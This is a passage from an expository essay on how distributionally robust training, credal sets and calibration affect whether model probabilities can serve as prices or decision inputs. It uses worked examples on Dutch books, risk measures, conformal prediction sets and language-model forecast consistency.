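Now suppose the engineers use group DRO with the sick and the healthy as the two groups. The set then contains every base rate from 0 to 1. This test is equally informative about both groups, so the least favourable base rate is 1/2, and training ends up weighting the classes equally. The odds of being sick after a positive result are 1 × 2 = 2, so the model outputs 2/3, or about 0.67.

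| Training | Output after a positive test | Output after a negative test | Loss on the sick | Loss on the healthy | Average loss at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.05 | 2.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Equal class weights | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The robust model succeeds by its own standard, since its loss on the worse-off group is less than a third as high. But its average loss is more than twice as high, and its probabilities are wrong for the population it was trained on. A probability of 0.67 would be correct if the base rate in use turned out to be 50%.

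Anyone who knows the class weights can undo the distortion. If training multiplied the weight of class $y$ by $w_y$, then

$$P(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{q(y \mid x)}{w_y},$$

where $q$ is the model's output. Here the sick went from 10% to 50% of the total weight, a factor of 5, and the healthy from 90% to 50%, a factor of 0.556. Dividing gives 0.667/5 = 0.133 for the sick and 0.333/0.556 = 0.6 for the healthy. These add up to 0.733, and 0.133/0.733 is 0.18 again.

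The correction requires the weights that training used. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) applies group DRO to a classifier of toxic comments. After every batch, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of 0.001 times that group's loss. The weights therefore depend on the whole course of training, and someone has to record them. A simpler method in the same study weights each example by the rarity of its group but caps the weight at 50, so the rarest groups may get less than an equal share of the total weight.

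The correction also assumes that the network fits the reweighted data well. Dividing out class weights shifts every output's log-odds by the same amount, and according to the toxicity study, uniform corrections can't repair errors specific to one subgroup.

### Minimising the worst losses

Other robust methods reweight individual losses, regardless of group. The best known minimises conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the highest fraction $\tau$ of losses (the highest 5% when $\tau = 0.05$). Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, point out that CVaR is also a worst case over a set. It equals the highest expected loss over all reweightings that multiply no outcome's probability by more than $1/\tau$.

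They prove that minimising CVaR breaks propriety. The proof uses a second way of writing CVaR, in which the model minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\ell - v)_+\bigr],$$

the average amount by which the loss $\ell$ exceeds a threshold $v$. Losses below $v$ count as 0. The threshold is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\tau$ from the rest, so there is a single threshold for the whole population.

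Löhr and colleagues show that outputting the true probabilities for an input is not optimal if some answers would then give a loss above the threshold $v$ and others a loss below it. They assume that every answer is possible, that the loss is finite and continuous near the truth, and that no answer's loss is exactly $v$. The model can do better by shifting a little probability towards the answers with losses above $v$. This lowers the average loss on those answers. It raises the loss on the others, but they stay below $v$, so the increase doesn't count.

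In their example, the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss threshold is 1/2. If the model outputs the true probabilities, its log loss is 0.22 when the likely answer occurs and 1.61 when the unlikely one does. Only the second loss counts, because only it exceeds the threshold. The model therefore does better by lowering the probability of the likely answer until the loss on that answer reaches 1/2, at $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$. The output is then about (0.61, 0.39), and the average excess over the threshold falls from 0.22 to 0.09. With the Brier score and a threshold of 1/4, the output is about (0.65, 0.35).

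If every input had true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a threshold of 1/2 would correspond to averaging the worst 51% of the losses. Reweighting could then raise the unlikely answer's probability from 0.2 to at most 0.2/0.51, or about 0.39. Among the distributions this allows, the least favourable is (0.61, 0.39), which has the highest entropy.

Unlike the distortion from class weights, the distortion from CVaR training can't always be undone from the output alone. Löhr and colleagues note that with this threshold the output is the same for every true probability above 0.61, so the model outputs 0.61 whether the likely answer has a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. If both answers have true probabilities between 0.39 and 0.61, it outputs the true probabilities, because both losses then exceed the threshold. The threshold depends on the whole population, so adding harder cases to the training data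 can also change the output for this input.

Which probabilities are optimal depends on where one takes the tail. Löhr and colleagues mention a variant that first averages the loss over the possible answers to each input, or over a subgroup, and then takes the worst of these averages. If this variant reweights only inputs, the true probabilities remain optimal. But a dataset usually has only one label per input, so a high loss could mean either that the model was wrong about the input or that it was right and an unlikely answer occurred.

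Someone who knows the true probabilities can profit from the clipped ones. If an operator sells tickets on the likely answer for 0.61, the buyer gains about 0.39 four times out of five and loses about 0.61 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.19 per ticket. The operator loses more with the disease model, where a trader who sells the operator tickets on D for 0.67 after a positive test gains 0.48 on average. Neither bet is a sure loss for the operator, since the model's probabilities add up to 1 in both cases.

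Löhr and colleagues consider the shift towards bad outcomes useful because it corrects for overconfidence, and they build a decision rule on it. That seems reasonable when a system's output is used for one particular decision with known losses, but the shift's usefulness there is a poor reason to read the output as a probability.

### Measured calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it should be right in 70% of the cases where its confidence is 0.7. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. An ECE of 10% means the two differ by ten percentage points on average.

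Measurements are mixed on whether robust models have a higher ECE than ordinary ones, as the theory might suggest. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, evaluated 326 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Eleven adversarially trained models had a calibration error of 0.0068, against 0.0056 for their standard counterparts. (This measure combines ECE with a second error, so the numbers aren't comparable with plain ECE.) The difference was only weakly significant, with a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2, while accuracy was clearly lower, at 74% against 82%. Across all 326 models, they found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration.

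Grabinski and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarial training improves the calibration of ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. Hesse and colleagues point out that earlier studies of how qualities like robustness and calibration are related used fewer and older models, which can lead to contradictory findings.

*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports a clearer benefit. Its set $U$ contains distributions reachable by moving the training data points a limited distance. The study added this kind of DRO to three methods that train image classifiers on blended images, and tested the classifiers on two sets of corrupted images. ECE fell in all six comparisons. It fell most for NoisyMix, one of the three methods, from 20.8% to 7.8% on one set and from 21.9% to 13.0% on the other. Accuracy changed by at most a quarter of a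 percentage point.

These results don't contradict Löhr and colleagues, whose proposition compares the output with the true probabilities. A network trained on finite data may start far from them. If it is overconfident, moving its output towards 1/2 can bring it closer to the true probabilities.

*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) helps explain why robust training pulls forecasts towards 1/2. ("Calibration" here means tuning the amount of robustness.) The paper studies a version of DRO that lets the weights of individual data points vary, with a penalty for moving far from equal weights. When the amount of robustness is small, this is almost the same as minimising the average loss plus a multiple of the loss's variance. A forecast of 1/2 has the same log loss whichever of two answers is true, so a penalty on variance favours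 forecasts near 1/2.

Gotoh and colleagues tested robust training on logistic regression with 569 breast-cancer samples. Compared with ordinary training, a little robustness improved the average log-likelihood on resampled data by 1.1% and reduced its variance by about 33%. Twice as much robustness left the average about the same as under ordinary training and reduced the variance by almost 40%.

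Some researchers reweight losses specifically to improve calibration. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) study several such methods in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, including focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with high confidence. They connect calibration error to selective classification, where a model may decline to answer, and report that their own reweighted loss gives competitive calibration across various datasets and networks.

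The same pull does harm when the model's probabilities are already right. In one experiment, *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* moved a perfectly calibrated classifier's probabilities towards 0.5. Its index of fragility, which measures how badly the classifier might rank cases if the data changed, improved while calibration got worse, so a better robustness score is not evidence of better probabilities.

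An average over all cases can also hide errors that cancel out. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) distinguishes calibration over the whole population from calibration within each group and, in the limit, for each individual input. The toxicity study therefore computes expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each subgroup and subtracts the background population's ECE.

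In the hospital example, suppose each hospital supplies half the patients. An ordinary model that can't tell the hospitals apart outputs 0.2 for every scan. It is perfectly calibrated overall, since 20% of patients have the disease, but off by 0.1 in each hospital. The robust model outputs 0.3, which is correct in one hospital and off by 0.2 in the other. Its overall calibration is worse, but a trader who knows which hospital each scan comes from gains an average of 0.1 per ticket from either model.

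## Using a robust model's probabilities as prices

In the hospital example, a firm could post the robust model's output of 0.3 as its price for a ticket on the disease D, or it could use the whole range of 0.1 to 0.3 to set prices. Some ways of setting prices expose the firm to a sure loss, while with others it loses money only to a trader who knows more than it does.

### One price against an informed trader

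Suppose the firm buys and sells tickets on D at a single price $q$, and a trader knows the true probability $p$. If $p$ is above $q$, the trader buys and gains $p - q$ on average. If $p$ is below $q$, the trader sells and gains $q - p$. The firm's expected loss per ticket is therefore $|p - q|$. If the firm knows only that $p$ lies between $l$ and $u$, and picks a price in that range, the loss is largest at one end:

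$$\max_{l \le p \le u} |p - q| = \max(q - l,\; u - q).$$

For the two hospitals, this gives:

| Firm's quote for a ticket on D | Trader's average gain if the rate is 10% | Trader's average gain if the rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Buys and sells at 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Buys and sells at 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Buys and sells at 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Buys at 0.1, sells at 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The best single price is the midpoint of the range, where the bound on what an informed trader can win is half the range's width. The robust model's 0.3 has twice that bound. When the range excludes 1/2, robust training with log loss picks the end nearest to 1/2, and the ends have the highest bound of any price in the range. The training minimises the worst-case log loss, not the most an informed trader can win.

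The trader has to know which hospital the patient is in. Someone who knows only the range can't count on an average profit at any price inside it, because the true probability might equal the price. Anyone who knows the range can profit on average from a price outside it.

With tickets on several outcomes and a total stake of 1, a trader who knows the true probabilities has an expected profit of at most the largest error in any one price. Andrews and Sarkar measure sure losses in nearly the same way, but they use the distance from the prices to the nearest valid probabilities instead of the true ones. The guaranteed profit therefore can't be higher than the informed trader's expected profit, but it can be far lower. For example, it is zero when D is priced at 0.3 and its absence at 0.7.

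### Separate prices for buying and selling

If the firm buys at the lower value $l$ and sells at the upper value $u$, it gains $p - l$ on average from each purchase and $u - p$ from each sale. Neither is negative while $p$ stays in the range, so the firm has no expected loss, and so no sure loss. It can have an expected loss if $p$ is outside the range. For example, if the firm starts trading in a third hospital where half the patients have D, an informed trader buys at 0.3 and gains 0.2 per ticket on average.

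This protection loses the firm some sales. Suppose a patient would pay up to 0.25 for a ticket on D as a kind of insurance. The firm asks 0.3 and misses the sale, which a firm with a single price of 0.2 would make. At 0.2, the sale would have earned 0.1 on average in the first hospital and lost 0.1 in the second. The firm can also miss a sure gain if it judges each offer alone, as with Elga's two bets.

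Finance has used this kind of worst-case pricing for a long time. A risk measure $\rho(X)$ is the amount of money that would make a position $X$ acceptable. Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Uncertainty Modelling and Conditioning with Convex Imprecise Previsions*, relate it to upper previsions by

$$\rho(X) = \overline{P}(-X),$$

so a coherent risk measure is a coherent upper prevision applied to the position's losses. If the firm has sold a ticket on D for 0.2, its position is 0.2 minus the ticket, and the risk measure is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The firm needs a reserve of 0.1. It would have needed none if it had charged 0.3, its worst-case selling price. Around 2010, Alexander Cherny and Dilip Madan built a theory of market prices called conic finance on the same formula, with the lowest expected value over a set of distributions as the bid and the highest as the ask.

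Some risk measures allow the risk per unit to grow with the size of the position, because a firm that must sell a large holding at once may have to accept a worse price. The matching buying prices have the form

$$\underline{P}(f) = \min_{P} \bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[f] + \alpha(P)\bigr),$$

where the penalty $\alpha(P)$ is never negative and is 0 for at least one distribution. The version of DRO that Gotoh and colleagues tested has worst cases of this form, since its penalty is 0 when all data points have equal weight. No price can be higher than the expected value under the unpenalised distribution, so these prices avoid sure loss. They needn't be fully coherent, though, as the price for ten tickets may be less than ten times the price for one.

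### Lower values from classifiers

An ordinary robust classifier gives no range of probabilities, so the firm needs another source for its bids and asks. The simplest is an ensemble of networks. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) takes the credal set to be all mixtures of the members' distributions. An event's probability under a mixture is an average of its probabilities under the members, so the lowest probability in the set always comes from one of the members. The firm can compute each member's probability and take the minimum.

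Pelessoni and Vicig describe the same procedure with human experts. The minimum of the experts' expected values is a coherent lower prevision. A cautious firm might also subtract a margin from the values of experts it distrusts. It can raise some experts' values and still avoid sure loss, provided it lowers at least one expert's values or leaves them unchanged, because no price can then exceed that expert's own value.

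*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) keeps only the lowest and highest probability of each class and allows every distribution within those ranges. This is also safe, but it can make the prices needlessly cautious, as with Walley's football fan. Suppose two networks give four classes the probabilities (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3). Both give "first or second class" a probability of 0.5, so the firm could buy and sell that ticket at 0.5. The separate ranges also allow (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), so the firm would instead buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6.

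A third method trains one network to output the lower values directly. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, uses belief functions, which spread a total weight of 1 over sets of classes. Weight on the set "cat or dog" represents evidence that the class is one of the two, without favouring either. An event's lower probability is the total weight on sets that lie entirely inside it, and its upper probability is the total weight on sets that overlap it. Ten classes give 1,013 sets of two or more, so the network uses only a small selection of them, such as 20. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) defends coherent lower probabilities for classifiers on Walley's grounds.

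Belief functions always give coherent ranges, but *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) points out that some coherent ranges don't come from any belief function. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the firm knows only that none has a probability above 1/2, so each outcome's range is 0 to 1/2. Since each outcome's lower probability is 0, a belief function must put all its weight on sets of at least two outcomes. All of that weight counts towards at least two upper probabilities, so these add up to at least 2, while the true upper probabilities add up to 1.5. A firm that used a belief function to cover this set would have to ask an average of at least 0.67 per ticket instead of 0.5, and it would lose trades unnecessarily.

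### Worst cases and midpoints as single prices

The firm gets into more serious trouble if it computes a worst case for each event separately and then both buys and sells at that value. Its prices would be 0.1 for a ticket on D and 0.7 for a ticket on its absence. A trader would buy both for 0.8 and collect 1, just as with the tickets at 0.3 and 0.5 earlier. In general, if exactly one of several outcomes must occur and their lower values are $l_1, \dots, l_n$, the firm's sure loss on a full set of tickets is

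$$1 - \sum_i l_i.$$

A firm can make a similar mistake without computing a lower value. When the three outcomes each have a probability of at most 1/2, a single robust classifier trained with log loss outputs 1/3 for each, which causes no sure loss. But suppose the engineers train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each outcome. Each outcome's probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, so its classifier outputs 1/2, the probability that makes the outcome hardest to predict. If the firm uses these outputs as prices, a trader can sell it all three tickets for 1.5 and pay out only 1. Each output is correct for its own problem, but no single distribution is least favourable for all three.

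Pricing each ticket at the midpoint of its probability range avoids a sure loss when there are two outcomes. If the probability of A ranges from $l$ to $u$, then that of not-A ranges from $1-u$ to $1-l$, and the two midpoints add up to 1. With the three outcomes, however, each midpoint is 0.25, so a trader can buy all three tickets for 0.75 and collect 1, which gives the firm a sure loss of 0.25. This happens even though 0.25 is the price that minimises the bound on expected loss for each ticket taken alone.

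Philosophers have discussed this problem. Elga first dismissed the midpoint rule because he thought it makes agents bet just as if they had precise probabilities. He withdraws that claim in his errata and credits a 2012 manuscript by Sarah Moss. It describes an agent that follows the rule but whose bets don't match those of any rational agent with precise probabilities. Elga concludes that the rule is even worse than he had thought.

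Rescaling the midpoints so that they add up to 1 removes the sure loss, but it can leave the firm with an expected loss to people who are no better informed than it is. For the three outcomes, rescaling gives 1/3 each, which is fine. But suppose there are four outcomes. The first has a probability of exactly 0.4, and the other three share the remaining 0.6, with at most 0.3 each. The midpoints are 0.4, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 0.85. Rescaling raises the first price to 0.47, although the firm knows that the probability is 0.4. Anyone else who knows this can sell the firm that ticket and gain 0.07 on average.

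A better repair is to pick one distribution from the set and take every price from it. Lennertz (2022) considers people who must always act on one such distribution and asks in what sense they lack precise credences. That is a fair challenge to someone who thinks the whole set should affect how people act, but a firm that only wants prices that avoid a sure loss can ignore it.

### Two models in one firm

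A firm that uses several models to set prices can face a sure loss even if each model's prices avoid one. Suppose one model gives A a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and another gives it a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The firm buys tickets on A at 0.6 using the first model and sells them at 0.5 using the second. A trader can buy at 0.5, sell at 0.6 and keep 0.1 whether or not A is true. The spread between each model's bid and ask doesn't prevent this.

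Pooled prices are safe only if the credal sets behind them share a distribution, and a firm can't check this by comparing models class by class. The earlier ensemble always gave "first or second class" a probability of 0.5. A second ensemble, with outputs of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2), has a range that overlaps the first's for every class. But it gives "first or second class" a probability of 0.6, so a trader can again buy at 0.5 and sell at 0.6.

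If the models disagree, the firm can quote the lowest bid and the highest ask among them. For A, it would buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.7. It misses some trades but can't suffer a sure loss, because it treats the models as one larger ensemble.

The second "model" can be as simple as a known base rate. In the earlier example of a disease that 10% of patients have, robust training with equal class weights produced an output of 0.67 after a positive test and 0.33 after a negative one. Suppose the firm trades at the base rate of 0.10 before the test and at the model's output afterwards. A trader buys a ticket on "sick" for 0.10, waits for the result and sells the ticket back for at least 0.33. The firm loses at least 0.23 whatever the test shows and whether or not the patient is sick. Its prices for "sick" and "healthy" add up to 1 both before and after the test, so checking either price list alone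 would not reveal the problem. Dividing out the class weights removes the sure loss, because the two outputs become 0.18 and 0.05, which lie on either side of 0.10.

### Language models and related questions

Even without a worst-case objective, ordinary language models produce probabilities that allow a sure loss when used as prices. Asher and Bhar (2024) explain why in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*. A language model spreads its probability over all possible strings of text. A sentence and its negation are only two of these strings, so their probabilities add to less than 1 if any other string has a positive probability. If the sentence has a probability of 0.02 and its negation 0.01, a firm that used these numbers as prices would sell a certain payment of 1 for 0.03. This mistake has the same form as the one with separate worst cases.

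Most tests instead ask the model to state a probability, which avoids that problem, but its answers can still be inconsistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked forecasters logically related questions in separate queries. They counted a pair of answers as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks that used negated questions and 56% of those that used paraphrases. On questions the researchers generated from news articles, the failure rates were 52% and 53%.

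More recent models still have the problem when they answer questions in separate chats. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested three models on 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules of probability. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book when the model answered in separate chats. When the model gave all its answers in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one scenario allowed a Dutch book for Gemma 4. The models could evidently apply the rules when their earlier answers were in the same chat.

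Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern with stock returns. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the next, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A trader who buys the first two tickets and sells the third makes 0.033 for certain. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the fifteen models, asking about all 14 events in one query reduced the guaranteed profit to about what rounding would produce. Irrelevant remarks could increase the profit by an order of magnitude. Two of the most damaging were that the requester had a gut feeling the probability was around 70% and that the requester felt optimistic.

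A robust classifier has an advantage here because its probabilities for the answers to one question always add up to 1, but a firm that asks it related questions separately can still face a sure loss. Dragonevskiy writes that no existing method for training credal classifiers guarantees that their prices avoid sure loss. This claim seems too strong for an ensemble that answers one question, because minimums over a fixed set of distributions are always coherent. The claim is right for several questions, since the sets for two wordings of the same question may have no distribution in common.

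Training can reduce the inconsistency. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to train a model on the outcomes of its forecasts. Its answers allowed less arbitrage afterwards, even though the training didn't reward consistency. Paleka and colleagues targeted consistency more directly, using a program that generates related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. The forecaster improved on the checks the program used, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy.

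Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a simulated trader that looks for Dutch books. This cut the trader's guaranteed profit from bets on a claim and its negation by two orders of magnitude. But a model can also satisfy the rule for negation by answering 50% to everything, and half the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewards calibration. At seven billion parameters, near-perfect coherence came with near-maximal confidence on most questions. Prices close to 0 and 1 can be perfectly coherent, but an informed trader gains almost 1 per ticket whenever such a model is wrong, so removing the sure loss may leave the largest possible expected loss in place.

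### Revaluing what the firm holds

So far the firm has used the model only to quote prices, but it may also use worst-case values to decide what to keep. After each piece of news, it would revalue its holdings and sell anything for which it was offered more than the new value. This recreates the coin example, where a ticket bought for 0.45 is sold for 0.25 after either answer, a sure loss of 0.20.

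Using a risk measure can lead a firm to make this sale. Before the answer, the ticket has a worst-case value of 0.5. If a firm paid 0.45 for it, the position's risk measure is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the firm needs no reserve. After either answer, the ticket's worst-case value is 0.2, and the firm needs a reserve of 0.25 to keep it. Selling for 0.25 locks in a loss of 0.20 but reduces the required reserve from 0.25 to 0.20. A risk manager who looks only at today's figures would approve the sale. The risk measure is coherent both before and after the answer, so testing each day's figures separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

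The firm can avoid the loss by trading only as Walley's agent does, which means refusing the 0.25. It would have to hold the extra reserve in the meantime, which is expensive if many positions become ambiguous at once. A firm that values everything with one distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule doesn't face this choice.

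## Feeding robust probabilities into other decisions

Most people who use probabilities use them for decisions other than trades, such as whether to repair a machine or treat a patient. Suppose the evidence puts the probability that a machine will fail between 0.1 and 0.3. As with the two hospitals, a robust model trained with log loss outputs 0.3. Whether 0.3 is cautious depends on what the user stands to gain or lose from a failure.

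### Cautious for one user, optimistic for another

A failure would cost the machine's owner 100, and a repair that prevents it costs 20. Someone with no stake in the machine can buy a ticket for 29 that pays 100 if the machine fails.

| Choice | Expected payoff if failure has probability 0.1 | Expected payoff if failure has probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine alone | −10 | −30 |
| Repair it | −20 | −20 |
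| Buy the ticket for 29 | −19 | 1 |
| Don't buy the ticket | 0 | 0 |

An owner who relies on the model's 0.3 repairs the machine, as an MEU agent with the whole range would. But someone who relies on the same number to value the ticket would think it worth 30, and so a bargain at 29. An MEU agent with no stake in the machine would refuse to pay 29, because the ticket's worst-case value is only 10. A probability of 0.3 is the worst case only for people who lose from a failure. A spare-parts dealer, who gains from failures, would be planning on the most favourable assumption in the set.

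Buying the ticket isn't reckless for an owner who can't repair the machine. The ticket replaces an expected cost of up to 30 with a certain cost of 29, so an MEU owner in this position buys it. No single probability leads the owner to buy and the outsider to refuse.

Grünwald's *Safe Probability* (2016) gives a general account of this problem. A decision-maker with a credal set may replace it with one "pragmatic" distribution, possibly a different one for each task. In the stronger versions, the distribution is safe for a task if the decision-maker does exactly as well on average as it predicts, whichever member of the set is true. The model's 0.3 is not safe in this sense for either leaving the machine alone or buying the ticket, because the members disagree about how likely a failure is. It provides only one-sided bounds. On average, the owner who leaves the machine alone loses at most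 30, and the ticket buyer gains at most 1.

Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to come with a statement of which inferences are safe to draw from it, though he thinks his theory is still too complicated for that. For a robust classifier, such a statement might cover little besides the classifier's own worst-case loss.

### Counting the same uncertainty twice

Suppose a maintenance department knows that models make mistakes, so it adds 0.1 to every probability it receives. It then acts on 0.4, which no distribution in the original set supports. If a repair costs 35, leaving the machine alone is better under every distribution in the set, since it costs at most 30 on average, and MEU would never recommend the repair. But at 0.4, leaving the machine alone seems to cost 40, so the department orders the repair and wastes between 5 and 25 on average.

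Adding a margin can be right. If the machine has moved to a hotter factory and the original set didn't allow for that, for example, extending the range to 0.4 may be right. But a single number doesn't show which doubts are already included in it, so three teams might each add 0.1 for the same doubt and raise 0.3 to 0.6.

*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) studies decision-makers who add their own protection against prediction errors. It shows that this protection can't increase their loss if every choice it leads to would also be optimal taking the prediction at face value. In that case, the protection only breaks ties. The department's margin does more than break ties, so the result doesn't cover it.

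### Passing on a set

There are three main ways to avoid these mistakes, and they protect different people:

| What the user receives | Who is protected | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The whole credal set | Any user who can compute a worst case | The set contains the true distribution |
| A model retrained for the decision | The user whose costs went into the training | The costs and the training set $U$ are right |
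| A calibrated probability | Any user who wants a high average payoff over many cases | New cases resemble those used for calibration |

Given the whole set, the owner can use 0.3 and the ticket buyer can use 0.1. If there are more than two outcomes, users need the set itself, not just a range for each outcome, as with Walley's football fan. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) treats two imprecise forecasts as equivalent if they give the same range of expected payoffs under every scoring rule, and shows that this happens exactly when they have the same credal set. But every user then needs a decision rule, and MEU has problems with sequences of choices.

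A prediction set is simpler: a list of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability, say 90%. Conformal prediction builds such lists from any model's outputs by checking them against past cases. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) show that these lists suit users who want the highest payoff they can count on with 90% probability. If such a user knows only the list, the policy with the best worst case is to choose the action whose lowest payoff over the list is highest, which is maxmin applied to outcomes instead of distributions. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that the same rule, applied to a suitably designed list, is optimal for a user who knows the full data distribution.

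The guarantee for finite data requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. It also holds only on average over cases, so if a tenth of the machines are in one factory, the lists could be wrong for every machine there and right everywhere else. The owner and the ticket buyer can both rely on the same list, but the best list for each depends on their payoffs.

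A 90% guarantee also doesn't limit the loss in the other 10% of cases. Suppose the list for a machine contains only "no failure", and this is right with 90% probability for that machine. An owner who wants only the 90% guarantee doesn't repair the machine, whether a failure would cost 100 or a million. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution that the coverage guarantee allows. Here that means a 10% chance of failure, so the owner repairs the machine if a failure would cost more than 200.

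Repairs also change the outcome that the list is meant to cover, so *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) requires coverage of the outcome that follows when people act on the lists.

### Retraining for one decision

*3D-Learning* (2026) trains a predictor to minimise the worst-case cost of the decision that its output leads to:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{P \in U} \; \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\text{cost}(\text{decision based on } \theta,\ \text{outcome})\bigr].$$

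This protects the person whose costs appear in the formula, as long as $U$ contains the true distribution. According to the paper, decision costs can be very sensitive to shifts in the data, which makes the choice of $U$ critical.

The model's output needn't be usable as a probability. Every output above 0.2 leads the owner to pay 20 for the repair, so all such outputs have the same training loss, and the model could just as well output 0.21 or 0.99. This doesn't harm the owner, but anyone who used the 0.99 to price tickets would risk losing money.

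*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It looks for one predictor of a yes-or-no outcome that leads to good decisions for every user who treats it as accurate, whatever their payoffs.

### Calibrated probabilities

If the forecasts are calibrated at every value from 0 to 1, no policy based on the forecasts alone gives a user a higher average payoff than treating them as true. This holds for both the owner and the ticket buyer. But the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

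Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, show that a much weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough for a cautious user. Decision calibration requires that, for each action, the average forecast matches the observed frequency across all the cases whose forecasts make that action look best. For the owner, this means the two must match among the machines with forecasts above 0.2, and separately among the rest.

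Trusting decision-calibrated forecasts provably has the best worst case among all policies based on them. An owner who trusts the forecasts takes the same action throughout each group of cases, so only the group's average failure rate affects the expected payoff. Decision calibration determines that average, so the expected payoff is the same in every world where the forecasts are decision calibrated. In one of those worlds every forecast is exactly right. No other policy has a higher expected payoff there, so none can have a better worst case.

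Individual forecasts can still be badly wrong. Suppose half the machines in the upper group have a forecast of 0.25 and half have 0.35. Their true failure rates could be 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. The owner would then do better to leave the 0.25 machines alone, but can't know this, because the rates could also be reversed.

One forecaster can serve several users if it meets the conditions for all of them. The ticket buyer acts when the forecast is above 0.29, so if a forecaster serves both people, its forecasts must be right on average in each of three ranges: below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.29, and above 0.29. A robust model that reports 0.3 for machines that fail 20% of the time doesn't meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes finitely many actions, payoffs that are linear in the outcome, and exact calibration on each group.

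With a weaker guarantee, the cautious user should no longer take each forecast at face value. Suppose the owner knows only that forecasts between 0.1 and 0.3 are right on average, and that they average 0.18. The best worst-case response to a forecast of 0.25 is then to treat it as 0.18 and skip the repair.

A network with a linear last layer, trained to convergence on squared error, meets a different condition automatically, which is that its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues worked out the cautious rule for this condition and tested it on two datasets, one about how much capacity a bicycle rental service should provide and one about how much to invest in California houses. They also changed the outcomes to hurt users who trust the forecasts, while keeping the errors uncorrelated with them:

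| Average payoff | Ordinary data: trusting | Ordinary data: cautious | Altered data: trusting | Altered data: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Houses | 0.216 | 0.207 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Caution lowered the average payoff by 2% to 4% on ordinary data and raised it by 5% to 7% on the altered data. That trade-off seems reasonable if shifts of this kind are at all likely.

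Perdomo and Recht, quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), think that calibration helps people communicate and means little beyond that. The paper replies that calibration on the relevant cases lets users predict how often each payoff will occur under a policy, although not when. For example, if 1,000 machines each have a calibrated failure forecast of 0.1 when left alone, someone who leaves them alone can budget for about 100 failures without knowing which machines will fail.

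### A forecaster that insures its users

Calibration doesn't help an individual user when the forecast they received was wrong. In *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, Zhao and Ermon (2020) propose that the forecaster insure its users by betting with them. In their example, Alice gains $10 from a medical product if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4. She agrees to pay the forecaster $6 if it works and to receive $6 if it doesn't. She then gains $4 either way, however wrong the forecast was.

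Any user can do the same by trading enough tickets at the forecast probability to make their total payoff equal in both outcomes. This uses de Finetti's two-sided price to protect customers. A forecaster that reports a range buys at the bottom of the range and sells at the top, as Walley's agent does. The user's average payoff, including the bet, is then certain to lie within the range that the forecast implied.

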